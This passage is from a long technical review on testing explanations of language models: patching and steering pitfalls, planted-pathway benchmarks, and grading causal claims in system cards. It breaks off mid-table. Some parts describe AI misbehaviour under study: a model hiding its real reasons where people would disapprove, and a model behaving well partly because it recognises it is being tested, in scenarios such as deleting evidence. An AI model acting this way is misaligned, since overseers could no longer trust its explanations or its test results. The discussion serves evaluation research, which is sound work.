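Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise the related objection that many earlier tests measure only whether a model is consistent with itself. The tests compare a model's explanations with its answers, which are both outputs, and the process that leads to an answer is usually unknown. That seems right as a description of what the tests observe. An inconsistency is still good evidence against an explanation, as the nursing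 example shows, while consistency is weaker evidence for it.

Different measures may also identify different explanations as faithful. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked self-explanations by two measures and found that the measures could disagree substantially. Researchers who report that an explanation is faithful should therefore name the test it passed.

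Finally, developers may train models on the score, as Mayne and colleagues suggest doing with NSG. This would probably make explanations more useful. A model might learn to add forecasts such as "I would give the same answer for anyone under 60", which help a predictor whether or not age affected the original decision. It might also learn simpler decision rules because they are easier to explain, and become somewhat less accurate as a result.

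Siegel and colleagues (2025) describe a more worrying possibility, that a model rewarded for both faithful explanations and human approval could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. Its average score would still be high, since most test questions don't involve such reasons. A developer who trains on NSG should keep whole subjects out of training, including some where an honest explanation would be embarrassing, and report the scores on those subjects separately.

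## Testing explanations of a model's internal mechanisms

Tests that change only the input often cannot reveal how a model produces its answers, so researchers studying the mechanism change the model's activations while it runs. This creates a problem similar to that of unrealistic inputs. During training, the later layers of a network receive only activations that training inputs produce, so training does little to determine how they respond to other activations.

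### Patching, ablation and steering

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use this example to explain activation patching:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activations of one part of the network.
2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence, but replace that part's activations with the saved ones.
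3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". If it does, that part probably helps the model recall where landmarks are.

Ablation removes a part's contribution, for example by setting its activations to zero. Steering adds a chosen direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the activations.

Makelov and colleagues also describe a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns a number x into three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and returns 2·h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

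| Edit | Activations | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| None, input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch h₃ from input 5 into input 1 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Ablate h₃ on input 5 | (5, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Steer input 1 by adding 3 to h₃ | (1, 0, 4) | 4 |
| Steer input 1 by adding 3 to h₂ | (1, 3, 1) | 7 |

The first three edits correctly show that h₃ matters. But the last edit changes the output most, by 6, even though h₂ contributes nothing to the network's output on any input. Someone who compared steering effects to find the mechanism would pick the wrong activation.

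### Activations that no input produces

No input could produce any of the four edited sets of activations, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal and h₂ is always 0. Patching combines values from two runs, much as shuffling a column combines values from two people. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping individual activations between runs will eventually produce abnormal combinations, unless the normal activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if they fill a disc of radius r around zero, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.4r from its centre. Steering can move activations much further from normal, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied a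 feature's value by up to 15.

Patching a large model can resemble feeding it garbled text. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. Across 200 pairs of answers, one reward model scored the preferred and rejected answers 6.4 points apart on average. For one of these pairs, patching a single component in the first layer changed the score by 30.3 points. The library copies activations position by position, so the twentieth token of one answer can receive values computed for the twentieth token of a different answer. This mismatch may account for much of the effect.

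### The subspace illusion

Features often seem to be spread over many activations, so researchers also patch along a direction v instead of replacing a whole component. If a and b are the activations from two runs and v has length 1, then

patched b = b + (v·a − v·b)·v

This gives b the same value along v that a has and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v automatically by adjusting it until the patch changes the model's answers as expected under a hypothesis.

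In the small network, let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the ignored h₁ with the inactive h₂. Patching along v from input 5 into input 1 gives h = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if v carried the signal. The two runs differ in h₁, which does not affect the output, but the patch transfers part of that difference to h₂, which does. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch works by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

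They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", it correctly predicts "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses the order of the names to do this, and that one MLP, a component of a layer, contributes little. They used DAS to look for the order of the names in this MLP and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

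To check each direction, they removed the part that has no effect on the output of the next set of weights. If a direction is genuine, the remaining part should have a similar effect to the full direction. In the table, 0% means the patch left the model's preference for the right name unchanged, and anything above 100% means it reversed the preference on average.

| Patch | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
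| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect, while the one in the residual stream keeps nearly all of it. Replacing the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer, which is hard to explain if the MLP normally passes information about which name came first to the rest of the model.

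The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so the activations can vary along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the output. A patch can make use of this variation. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLPs between two communicating parts of a model. They also use the illusion to explain why researchers can change a fact that a model recalls by editing weights that don't seem to store it.

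### The dispute over how common it is

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that this geometry will be common, but regard it as a fact about how networks represent information, not an illusion. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch changed at most 4.2% of answers, compared with about 85% in their own research on another model, so they think the search failed to find anything.

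Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several components can contribute to one signal, so a patch that removes about half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. That seems right, but the result for the whole MLP is more important evidence, and the low success rate does not explain it. One possible explanation is that the MLP carries the order of the names twice, with opposite effects that cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this as an equivalent description, but find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain signals that cancel exactly.

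Wu and colleagues also argue that the check would reject h₃, the correct answer in the small network. They remove the ignored part of (0, 0, 1), patch from input 5 into input 1 along what remains, and get 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula needs a direction of length 1, and what remains is shorter. Rescaling it gives 5, the full effect, rather than strengthening their point as they expect. The illusory direction also gives 5 after the same steps, because this network has only one output and the remaining part, once rescaled, is always (0, 2, 1)/√5. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions here, though it can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

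The disagreement is partly about what a successful patch should show. Patching along either direction changes the small network's output as intended, which is enough to show that both directions can control the output. A claim about how the network normally computes its answer has to meet a higher standard, and only h₃ meets it.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations from their normal range. The first adds the average difference in activations between two classes of input, and the second is a version of DAS. The third replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and give it a label, such as "legal language",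 after looking at the inputs that activate it.

With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the normal ones than two sets of normal activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues measured this with the earth mover's distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. Because it compares whole sets, it does not measure what share of individual edits left the normal range. They also stress that leaving the normal range does not by itself make a method's conclusions wrong.

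A departure from normal activations is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the later layers. If W is the next weight matrix and a departure v satisfies W·v = 0, then W·(h + v) = W·h. For example, patching h₃ in the small network produces (1, 0, 5), which never occurs normally, but the mismatch between h₁ and h₃ doesn't affect the output.

Grant and colleagues describe two harmful kinds of unrealistic activation. In one of their examples, a network answers "A" if the sum of three units is above zero, and the third unit is inactive on all normal activations. They took two activations from class B and added the average difference between the classes. The answer changed to "A" both times, but in one case the only active unit was the third, which inputs from class A never activate.

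The other kind of harm appears only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third answer, "C", and a value representing context, the same patch still produced "A" if the context value was low. At 0.8 it produced "C", though the unpatched network would not answer "C" at that value. A tester who tried only a few contexts could miss this.

One remedy is to move a patched activation to the nearest weighted average of normal ones. In the first example, this removes the false success but also the other success, which came from a unit that class A does use. The network doesn't output "A" even for the plain average of its two class A activations, so an average of normal activations can be abnormal too.

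This could also affect the training loss that Grant and colleagues apply to DAS. For every patched activation ĥ, they average normal activations that have the feature values the patch was supposed to produce. Calling this average h*, they minimise

loss = L + ε·[½·‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½·cos(ĥ, h*)]

where L penalises wrong answers, ε sets the weight of the new term, and cos measures how closely two directions agree. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small ε brought the patched activations closer to normal without reducing accuracy. On artificial data, a modified version that used only the new term reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions it found worked better on a part of the data left out of the search. But the loss penalises harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues say that smaller departures do not guarantee the absence of hidden pathways.

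### Measuring the distance from normal activations

A simple check is to measure how unusual an edited activation is. Nadaf's library uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

where a is the edited activation, μ is the average of the normal activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each one varies and which ones vary together. For example, take two activations with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The point (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, but (1, −1) has a distance of about 6.3. Each value is ordinary by itself, but the second combination is very rare.

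The library flags activations with D above 2. For a single activation, that is more than two standard deviations from the average, which happens about 5% of the time if the values follow a normal distribution. With more activations, the same threshold flags far too many ordinary cases, because the typical distance in d dimensions is about √d. With 10 independent activations, about 95% of ordinary cases would exceed 2. The reward models in Nadaf's experiments have 4,096 activations at each position, so the typical distance would be about 64. A better threshold is the 99th percentile of D in a separate sample of ordinary activations. The tester also needs more samples than dimensions to calculate Σ⁻¹, or has to reduce the number of dimensions first.

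Even with a suitable threshold, distance alone doesn't show whether a patch worked through the normal mechanism. In the small network, the genuine patch gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 from the nearest normal activation in ordinary distance. The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is only 2.4 away. To separate harmless from harmful departures, the library uses the size of the effect. It counts a flagged patch as harmful if the patch changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs. But a successful patch should have a large effect, so this rule would also count the genuine patch as harmful.

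### A benchmark with planted pathways

Researchers usually cannot check such verdicts, because nobody knows which patches in a real model worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway starts with a unit that computes

activity = max(0, u·x − b)

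where x is the input to a later layer and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. An edit can still push u·x above b and activate it.

The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she". Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million edits and compared the results with the pathways on and off. If an edit produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a success through the wrong mechanism.

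Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the layers after the edit. It records the range of each unit in normal runs that give the same answer, then repeats the edited run with every unit forced to stay within its range:

HPC = (lead of the chosen answer − its lead after forcing) / typical lead

A negative result counts as 0. If HPC is high, the answer depended on activity outside the normal range.

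The table shows how well each detector tells wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover averages for the different models, tasks and pathway types. In the last column, the pathways act through 128 existing units that all stay within their normal ranges, so only their combination is unusual.

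| Detector | Some units leave their range | Only the combination is unusual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the nearest normal activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' method | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC with projection onto nearby normal activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Grant and colleagues' method adds the abnormal part of an edited activation to ordinary runs and records the largest change in output. Distance to the nearest normal activation often scored below 0.5, so edited activations tended to be closer to normal when the edit succeeded through the wrong mechanism than when it succeeded genuinely, as in the small network. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit.

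HPC's high scores in the first column are weaker evidence than they seem, because forcing a planted unit back to its normal value of zero is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen determined the correct answer. They call these cases a sanity check and treat the last column as the real test. No detector is reliable on every model and task in that column.

Searching for a direction, as DAS does, makes the problem worse. When planted pathways pushed units out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes in the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways, compared with 0.2% to 76% in the "is" or "are" task. On GPT-2, a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers cut the pronoun figure from nearly all to under 5%. But when Liu and Chen kept the penalty and prevented DAS from using the genuine directions, at least 92% of the remaining pronoun successes came mainly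 from the planted pathways.

They also ran HPC on the original models, which bears on the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues. With standard methods, activity outside the normal range contributed more than a typical lead in at most 0.8% of successful edits. When they barred DAS from using the main directions, the figure reached about 30% in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the "is" or "are" task. They treat these edits as candidate harmful cases, since nobody knows the true mechanism. The low overall figure gives some support to the view that harmful cases are uncommon. However, the test caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases where only the combination was unusual, so pathways of that kind could be common but undetected.

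### Feature dictionaries on new data

An explanation that uses a sparse autoencoder can fail even if nobody edits the activations, because its dictionary may not suit the text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that new kinds of text change the main directions in which a model's activations vary, while the dictionary keeps the directions it learned from the old text. They measure the mismatch by

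gap = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

where each Π is a matrix that projects activations onto one of the two sets of directions. The gap is zero when the sets span the same space. In a small artificial network, both the gap and the dictionary's reconstruction error grew steadily as the inputs became less like the training data.

They then tested language models on recent web pages, financial filings, and prompts designed to elicit false statements. Their remedy rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and refits it, which takes about 2,000 unlabelled activations and less than three seconds on the two smaller models. To measure faithfulness, they removed the 32 most important features and recorded how much the model's score for its answer fell. On the false-statement prompts, adapting one kind of dictionary raised the result from 0.737 to 0.963 for GPT-2, but only from 0.789 to 0.794 for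 the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

The language model results compare the old and adapted dictionaries on the same new text, so they show that adaptation can help but don't measure how much faithfulness the old dictionary had lost. The gap is also an incomplete explanation, because rotating the dictionary without refitting it closed the gap completely but lowered the GPT-2 result from 0.74 to 0.44. Removing features can itself create abnormal activations, so part of any improvement might come from more disruptive removals. Even so, a researcher who labelled a feature using web pages should check the label again before using it to explain how a model reads financial filings.

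### Controls for a claim about a mechanism

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations may alter its output, so the tester should repeat a steering experiment with random directions of the same length, in the same layer and on the same prompts. If the chosen direction is no different from a random one, it has a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than all of 99 random directions.

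In a large network, comparing against a random direction can be too easy a test. With 4,096 activations, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, so a random direction may barely overlap with those the model uses. A harder control is the difference between the activations of two unrelated prompts, rescaled to the same length as the direction being tested.

Varying the steering strength also helps, since a sudden jump in the effect may mean that a new pathway has become active. But a smooth curve is weak evidence if the steering happens close to the output. Nadaf steered a reward model along six directions, such as "agreement" and "formality", and the score rose almost linearly along each one. Each slope was about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with the model's final scoring weights. Multiplying by those weights would produce the same pattern, so the experiment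 provides little information beyond the alignments.

**Held-out prompts.** A search method like distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction that works only on the prompts used in the search. The tester should set aside other prompts beforehand, including some with different wording and topics. If the direction also works on these, the effect generalises, but the proposed mechanism may still be wrong. Liu and Chen evaluated every edit on held-out prompts, and many of the edits still worked through planted pathways.

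To test whether one component makes a model refuse a request, researchers can copy that component's activations from a run without a refusal into a run with one. If the refusal stops, the component was necessary in that run. If copying in the opposite direction produces a refusal, the component is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. When either of two components can cause the refusal alone, replacing one component's activations doesn't stop it, but copying one component's activations into a run without a refusal is enough to produce it. When the refusal needs both components, replacing either one's activations stops it, but copying in only one has no effect.

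The illusory direction in the small network passes both tests. Removing it from input 5 leaves (2.5, −2.5, 5) and an output of 0, and patching it from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 5. It fails only when we patch all of h₁ and h₂ together, which gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. The tester should therefore also patch the whole component that contains the direction, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP in GPT-2. If that has no effect, redundancy or cancelling signals could be the reason. Until further tests show this, the tester should claim only that changing the direction changes the answer.

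## Sorting and grading causal statements in model cards and system cards

Most people who rely on an AI model read what its developer has published about it rather than running their own experiments. These publications often include causal claims, such as that a safeguard made the model produce fewer harmful answers. This claim implies that the model would produce more harmful answers if someone removed the safeguard, so readers can ask for the same kind of evidence as for any other explanation.

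A model card, a format researchers proposed in 2019, describes a model's intended use, training, test results and limitations. A system card also covers the product around the model, such as filters that block harmful requests. These documents have grown quickly. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) lists a one-page card for GPT-3 in 2020 and a 60-page card for GPT-5 in 2025, and mentions one of more than 200 pages for Claude Opus 4.6.

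### What the documents contain and how well they support it

In October 2022, fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) searched all 32,111 cards for keywords and found a section on training in 74.3% of them, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

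Later surveys differ on how much has changed. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covered about 98,000 models and found an entry for technical limitations in 16.7% and a safety risk assessment in 9.8%. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found some safety evaluation in about 65% of 100 cards, though it was often superficial. Differences in the surveys' samples and definitions probably explain much of the gap.

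A card can have a safety section and still give readers no way to check its claims. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026) rated the verifiability of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The claims came from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a project that runs many language models through the same tests. The middle column below is what remains after the other two.

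| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims, though an unsubstantiated claim can still be true. This is almost exactly the interval you would get if the 412 claims were independent, but they came from 92 documents. Claims in the same document are probably supported about equally well, so the true uncertainty is likely larger. The overall share also depends on the mix of documents, since a report from an outside testing project may be easier to verify than a developer's own card.

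In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury used a stricter test, asking whether readers could validate a claim using only the information released with it. Of 61 claims by 12 developers, 21% passed, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Claims usually failed because the wording was ambiguous, the test was not fully described, or readers had no access to the materials needed to repeat it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible.

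These percentages don't separate causal statements from plain results such as "The model refused 95% of requests." Causal statements would probably do worse, because they need a comparison as well as a result.

### Finding the causal statements

The first step is to collect everything the developer has published about the model. *ES-Trace* (2026) recommends starting with the model card and following its links, because the papers it cites may contain evidence that the card leaves out.

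The next step is to separate claims from other text. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues did this for parts of the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026). They kept statements about the model's training, behaviour or results, and excluded plans, advice to users and descriptions of benchmarks. A program proposed 178 candidates, and three people classified 56 of them as safety claims by majority vote. The program found only 10 of the 15 relevant sections, so reading the whole document is safer.

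Some claims are openly causal and use words like "because", "due to" or "leads to". Others imply causation with a verb such as "reduces", "improves", "drives", "prevents" or "enables". A third group implies it through the order of events, as in "After additional training, the model gave fewer harmful answers." The reader can check a doubtful claim by rewriting it as "If we changed A and nothing else, B would change." If the new sentence matches what the developer seems to mean, the claim is causal.

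This check also removes sentences that only sound causal. "Model B reduces errors by 20% compared with Model A" may only be a comparison of two error rates. "Refusals drive the lower score" may be arithmetic, if the test counts every refusal as a wrong answer. The Claude Opus 4.8 card's statement that declining to answer answerable questions "reduces informativeness" is close to true by definition.

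The wording of a causal statement doesn't reliably show how strong the evidence is. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads before and after with those of 92 similar models. In the abstract, they write that adding cards was "moderately correlated" with an increase in downloads, but in the introduction they write that the same intervention "resulted in" one. An intervention with a comparison group can support a causal claim, so the first phrase understates what the design can support, and a reader who saw only that phrase would classify the result as an association.

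### Four kinds of causal statement

The examples in this table are invented. "Weights" means the model's parameters, which some developers publish.

| What the statement says | Example | Test | Who can run it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An input causes a behaviour | "The model is more cautious when a prompt mentions a child." | Change that detail in realistic prompts | Anyone with access to the model |
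| A training step or safeguard causes a change | "Safety training reduced harmful answers." | Build or run the model with and without it | Usually only the developer |
| An internal feature causes a behaviour | "A deception feature drives false answers." | Patch or steer the feature | Anyone with the weights |
| A test condition explains a score | "The lower score is due to the time limit." | Repeat the test with only that condition changed | Anyone with access to the model, if the test is public |

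Some sentences combine two kinds of causal claim. For example, "Safety training makes the model cautious when a prompt mentions a child" makes one claim about an input and another about training. The evidence for one may be much better than for the other, so the reader should grade them separately.

**Inputs.** A claim that an input feature affects the output would be established if changing that feature in realistic prompts had a clearly larger effect than control changes. Outsiders can run this test through an ordinary account, but they should record the date and model version because a developer can update a hosted model at any time. They may find few claims to test. The original model card format has a section for factors that influence accuracy, but Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) found in *Model Cards Revisited* that actual cards rarely describe them.

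To test a causal claim about a training step or safeguard, the tester has to change the training and use prompts only to measure the result. Good evidence would come from comparing several models trained with the step to several otherwise identical models trained without it. Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor instead, as in the GPT-5 card's claim, cited by Khuu and colleagues, that better data filtering reduced leaks of personal information. Two generations of a model differ in many other ways, so this comparison shows only an association.

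Outsiders can occasionally test causal claims themselves. If a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after its final stages of training, anyone can compare the two versions, though this measures the combined effect of those stages. If the developer also publishes the data and settings for one step, a well-equipped laboratory can repeat that step on the earlier model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that would help readers judge such claims. The checklist covers whether the developer compared the model's safety with the base model's, how large the test set was, and whether people or a language model judged the answers.

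To establish that an internal feature causes a behavior, someone has to patch or steer the feature, with the same controls as for any claim about a mechanism. Whether the feature is named correctly needs separate evidence. For example, steering along a direction labelled "deception" might produce false answers because the direction represents fiction. If the weights are secret, only the developer can run these tests.

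**Test conditions.** The tester should run the same model on the same questions and change only the condition. Random variation can also affect results. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes that fairness evaluations report how much their results vary with the random seed and text-generation settings. Outsiders often cannot recreate the test conditions. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula found that some headline results depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

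Testers cannot easily control whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes restricting the claim when behaviour differs between testing and deployment. If an effect is weaker in deployment, the developer should report the direction and approximate size of the difference. If the effect reverses, the claim should apply only to test conditions.

Moshood and colleagues judged that outsiders could test 29 of their 56 claims by prompting the model (20 of the 31 about Claude Opus 4.8 and 9 of the 25 about GPT-5.5). Of the other 27, 18 concerned behaviour that users cannot observe or an evaluation that they cannot repeat, and 6 concerned a component, such as a filter, in isolation. For the remaining 3, no prompt could give an objective answer. The number of causal claims that outsiders can check is probably smaller, because a claim that includes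 a measurable rate generally counts as testable under these rules, but measuring a failure rate doesn't show what lowered it.

### A grading scale

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The scale below applies these questions to causal statements. It is original to this reference and has no official standing.

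| Grade | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Reproduced by outsiders | People independent of the developer repeated a controlled intervention and found a similar effect |
| Intervention with controls | Someone changed the stated cause and compared the effect with control changes and ordinary variation |
| Intervention without controls | Someone changed the stated cause but didn't check whether other changes would have had the same effect |
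| Association | The stated cause and effect occur together, for example across several models |
| Assertion | The developer gives no evidence |

The middle grades roughly match the associational and interventional rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation. A correlation's grade doesn't rise when an outsider confirms it, because repeating the measurement doesn't rule out other causes.

The grade applies to the claim as worded. If a developer tested a safeguard only on English prompts but claims that it works in every language, the claim about English may get a high grade, while the rest is an assertion. The grade doesn't measure the size or direction of an effect, so the reader should record both. A controlled intervention that shows no effect is strong evidence against a claim.

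Only published evidence counts toward the grade, which can be unfair to a developer who ran a careful experiment but did not publish it. An outside auditor could help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for third parties to verify developers' safety claims using deep access to non-public information. An auditor who only reads the developer's results can confirm that a controlled experiment took place, but the top grade would require the auditor to repeat it.

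### An invented safeguard

Suppose a system card says that a new round of safety training reduces failures from 12% to 8%, with 500 harmful prompts in each condition. A failure is an answer that helps with the harmful request, so there were 60 failures without the training and 40 with it. If the two conditions used different prompts, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96·√(0.12·0.88/500 + 0.08·0.92/500) = 0.037

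The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 7.7. The developer might prefer to say that the training cut failures by a third, but the interval for that figure runs from about 2.5% to 54%.

Using the same 500 prompts in both conditions would usually give a more precise estimate. If 30 prompts failed only without the training and 10 failed only with it, the difference is still 4 points, but the interval narrows to about 1.5 to 6.5.

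Neither interval includes the variation between training runs. Two models trained in the same way with different random seeds will have slightly different failure rates, and the card compares just one model of each kind. Let s be the standard deviation of the failure rate between such runs, in percentage points. With different prompts in each condition, the margin becomes

1.96·√(1.89² + 2s²)

where 1.89 is the standard error from the prompts alone. Once s exceeds about 0.54, the interval includes zero. If s is 1.5, the interval runs from −1.6 to 9.6. Training five models of each kind and testing each one on its own 500 prompts would narrow it to about 1.1 to 6.9, after allowing for having to estimate the variation from only ten models.

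The same two percentages could earn any of the five grades:

- If the card gives them without saying what it compared, the claim is an assertion.
- If 12% belongs to last year's model and 8% to the new one, the evidence is an association.
- If the developer trained the same starting model with and without the safety training, it is an intervention without controls.
- Adding repeated training runs and suitable control conditions makes it an intervention with controls.
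- If an independent laboratory repeats the controlled experiment and finds a similar fall, outsiders have reproduced it.

A model that had learned to refuse a third of all requests at random would also reduce failures from 12% to 8%. To rule this out, the developer should test harmless requests as a control and report how many the model refuses. Another useful control is a model that received the same amount of extra training on neutral text, since any further training may change how often a model refuses.

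Errors by an automatic judge can also create a difference between conditions. Moshood and colleagues used three automatic classifiers to find cases where a reworded prompt turned a refusal into a harmful answer. The classifiers flagged 312 cases, but human reviewers confirmed only 19, partly because many rewordings had changed the request's harmful intent. If the safety training alters how the model phrases its refusals, an automatic judge may make more mistakes in one condition than in the other. People who don't know which model wrote each answer should check a sample from both models.

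Finally, none of the prompts should come from the safety training data, because a model may have learned to refuse a benchmark's standard wording without refusing the same request in ordinary language.

### Causal Cards

A short summary of this experiment would probably leave out most of these conditions. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a document called a Causal Card, which is meant to keep such conditions attached to a claim when it passes from analysts to managers and auditors. The card is designed for claims about fairness. Each card covers one claim and has six parts, which the table applies to the invented safety training.

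| Part of the card | Possible entry |
| --- | --- |
| Context and claim | Safety training reduces failures on harmful requests; the developer cites this in deciding to release the model |
| Causal account | The model recognises more harmful requests, or it refuses more requests of every kind |
| Assumptions and omissions | One training run per condition; an automatic judge; no harmless requests |
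| Stability | The interval includes zero if failure rates vary between runs by more than about half a point |
| Status | Assumption-sensitive |
| Response | Keep the other safeguards and repeat the experiment with five runs per condition |

The status can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, depending on whether the finding holds under other reasonable assumptions. Zanna and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for these labels.

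Their example uses census data on income, as Frye and colleagues' experiment did. They ran three algorithms that try to infer causes from correlations. The first found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect ones. The second also found the direct path from sex but found no path from race. The third left most relationships unresolved. Of race, sex, age and marital status, only marital status had a definite path to salary. Their card therefore labels the finding "assumption-sensitive / unresolved". They stress that "no race-related causal pathway was identified under this specification" is a much weaker statement than "race does not influence salary", because the data omit discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education.

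A Causal Card would add to the grading scale by recording which assumptions could overturn a claim and what the institution decided to do despite the uncertainty. For a claim graded "intervention without controls", for example, the card would specify that the missing controls are harmless requests.

Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether people would understand the cards or act on them, and they offer no general rule for deciding which alternative explanations to include. A developer who fills in its own card could leave out the awkward ones. The census example also differs from most claims in system cards because nobody can rerun a society with one cause removed, whereas a developer can usually retrain a smaller model or switch off a filter. In a system card, "unresolved" is therefore a reasonable entry only if the card also explains why nobody has run the experiment.

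## Worked checks of statements from published system cards

The checks below grade statements that developers have made about their own models, on the scale from "assertion" up to "reproduced by outsiders". Published statements are harder to grade than invented ones because they often mix several claims. Each check covers, in order, the wording, kind of statement, evidence, controls, realism, range, grade, and a test that would change the grade.

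### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 claims that the model's "propensity to avoid misaligned behavior is partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". This means that an internal feature, the model's recognition of tests, is claimed to be part of the cause of its good behaviour. Only Anthropic can test this claim directly, because the model's weights are secret.

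Anthropic's researchers picked 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model against each direction while it responded to scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence.

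| Scenarios | Unsteered responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
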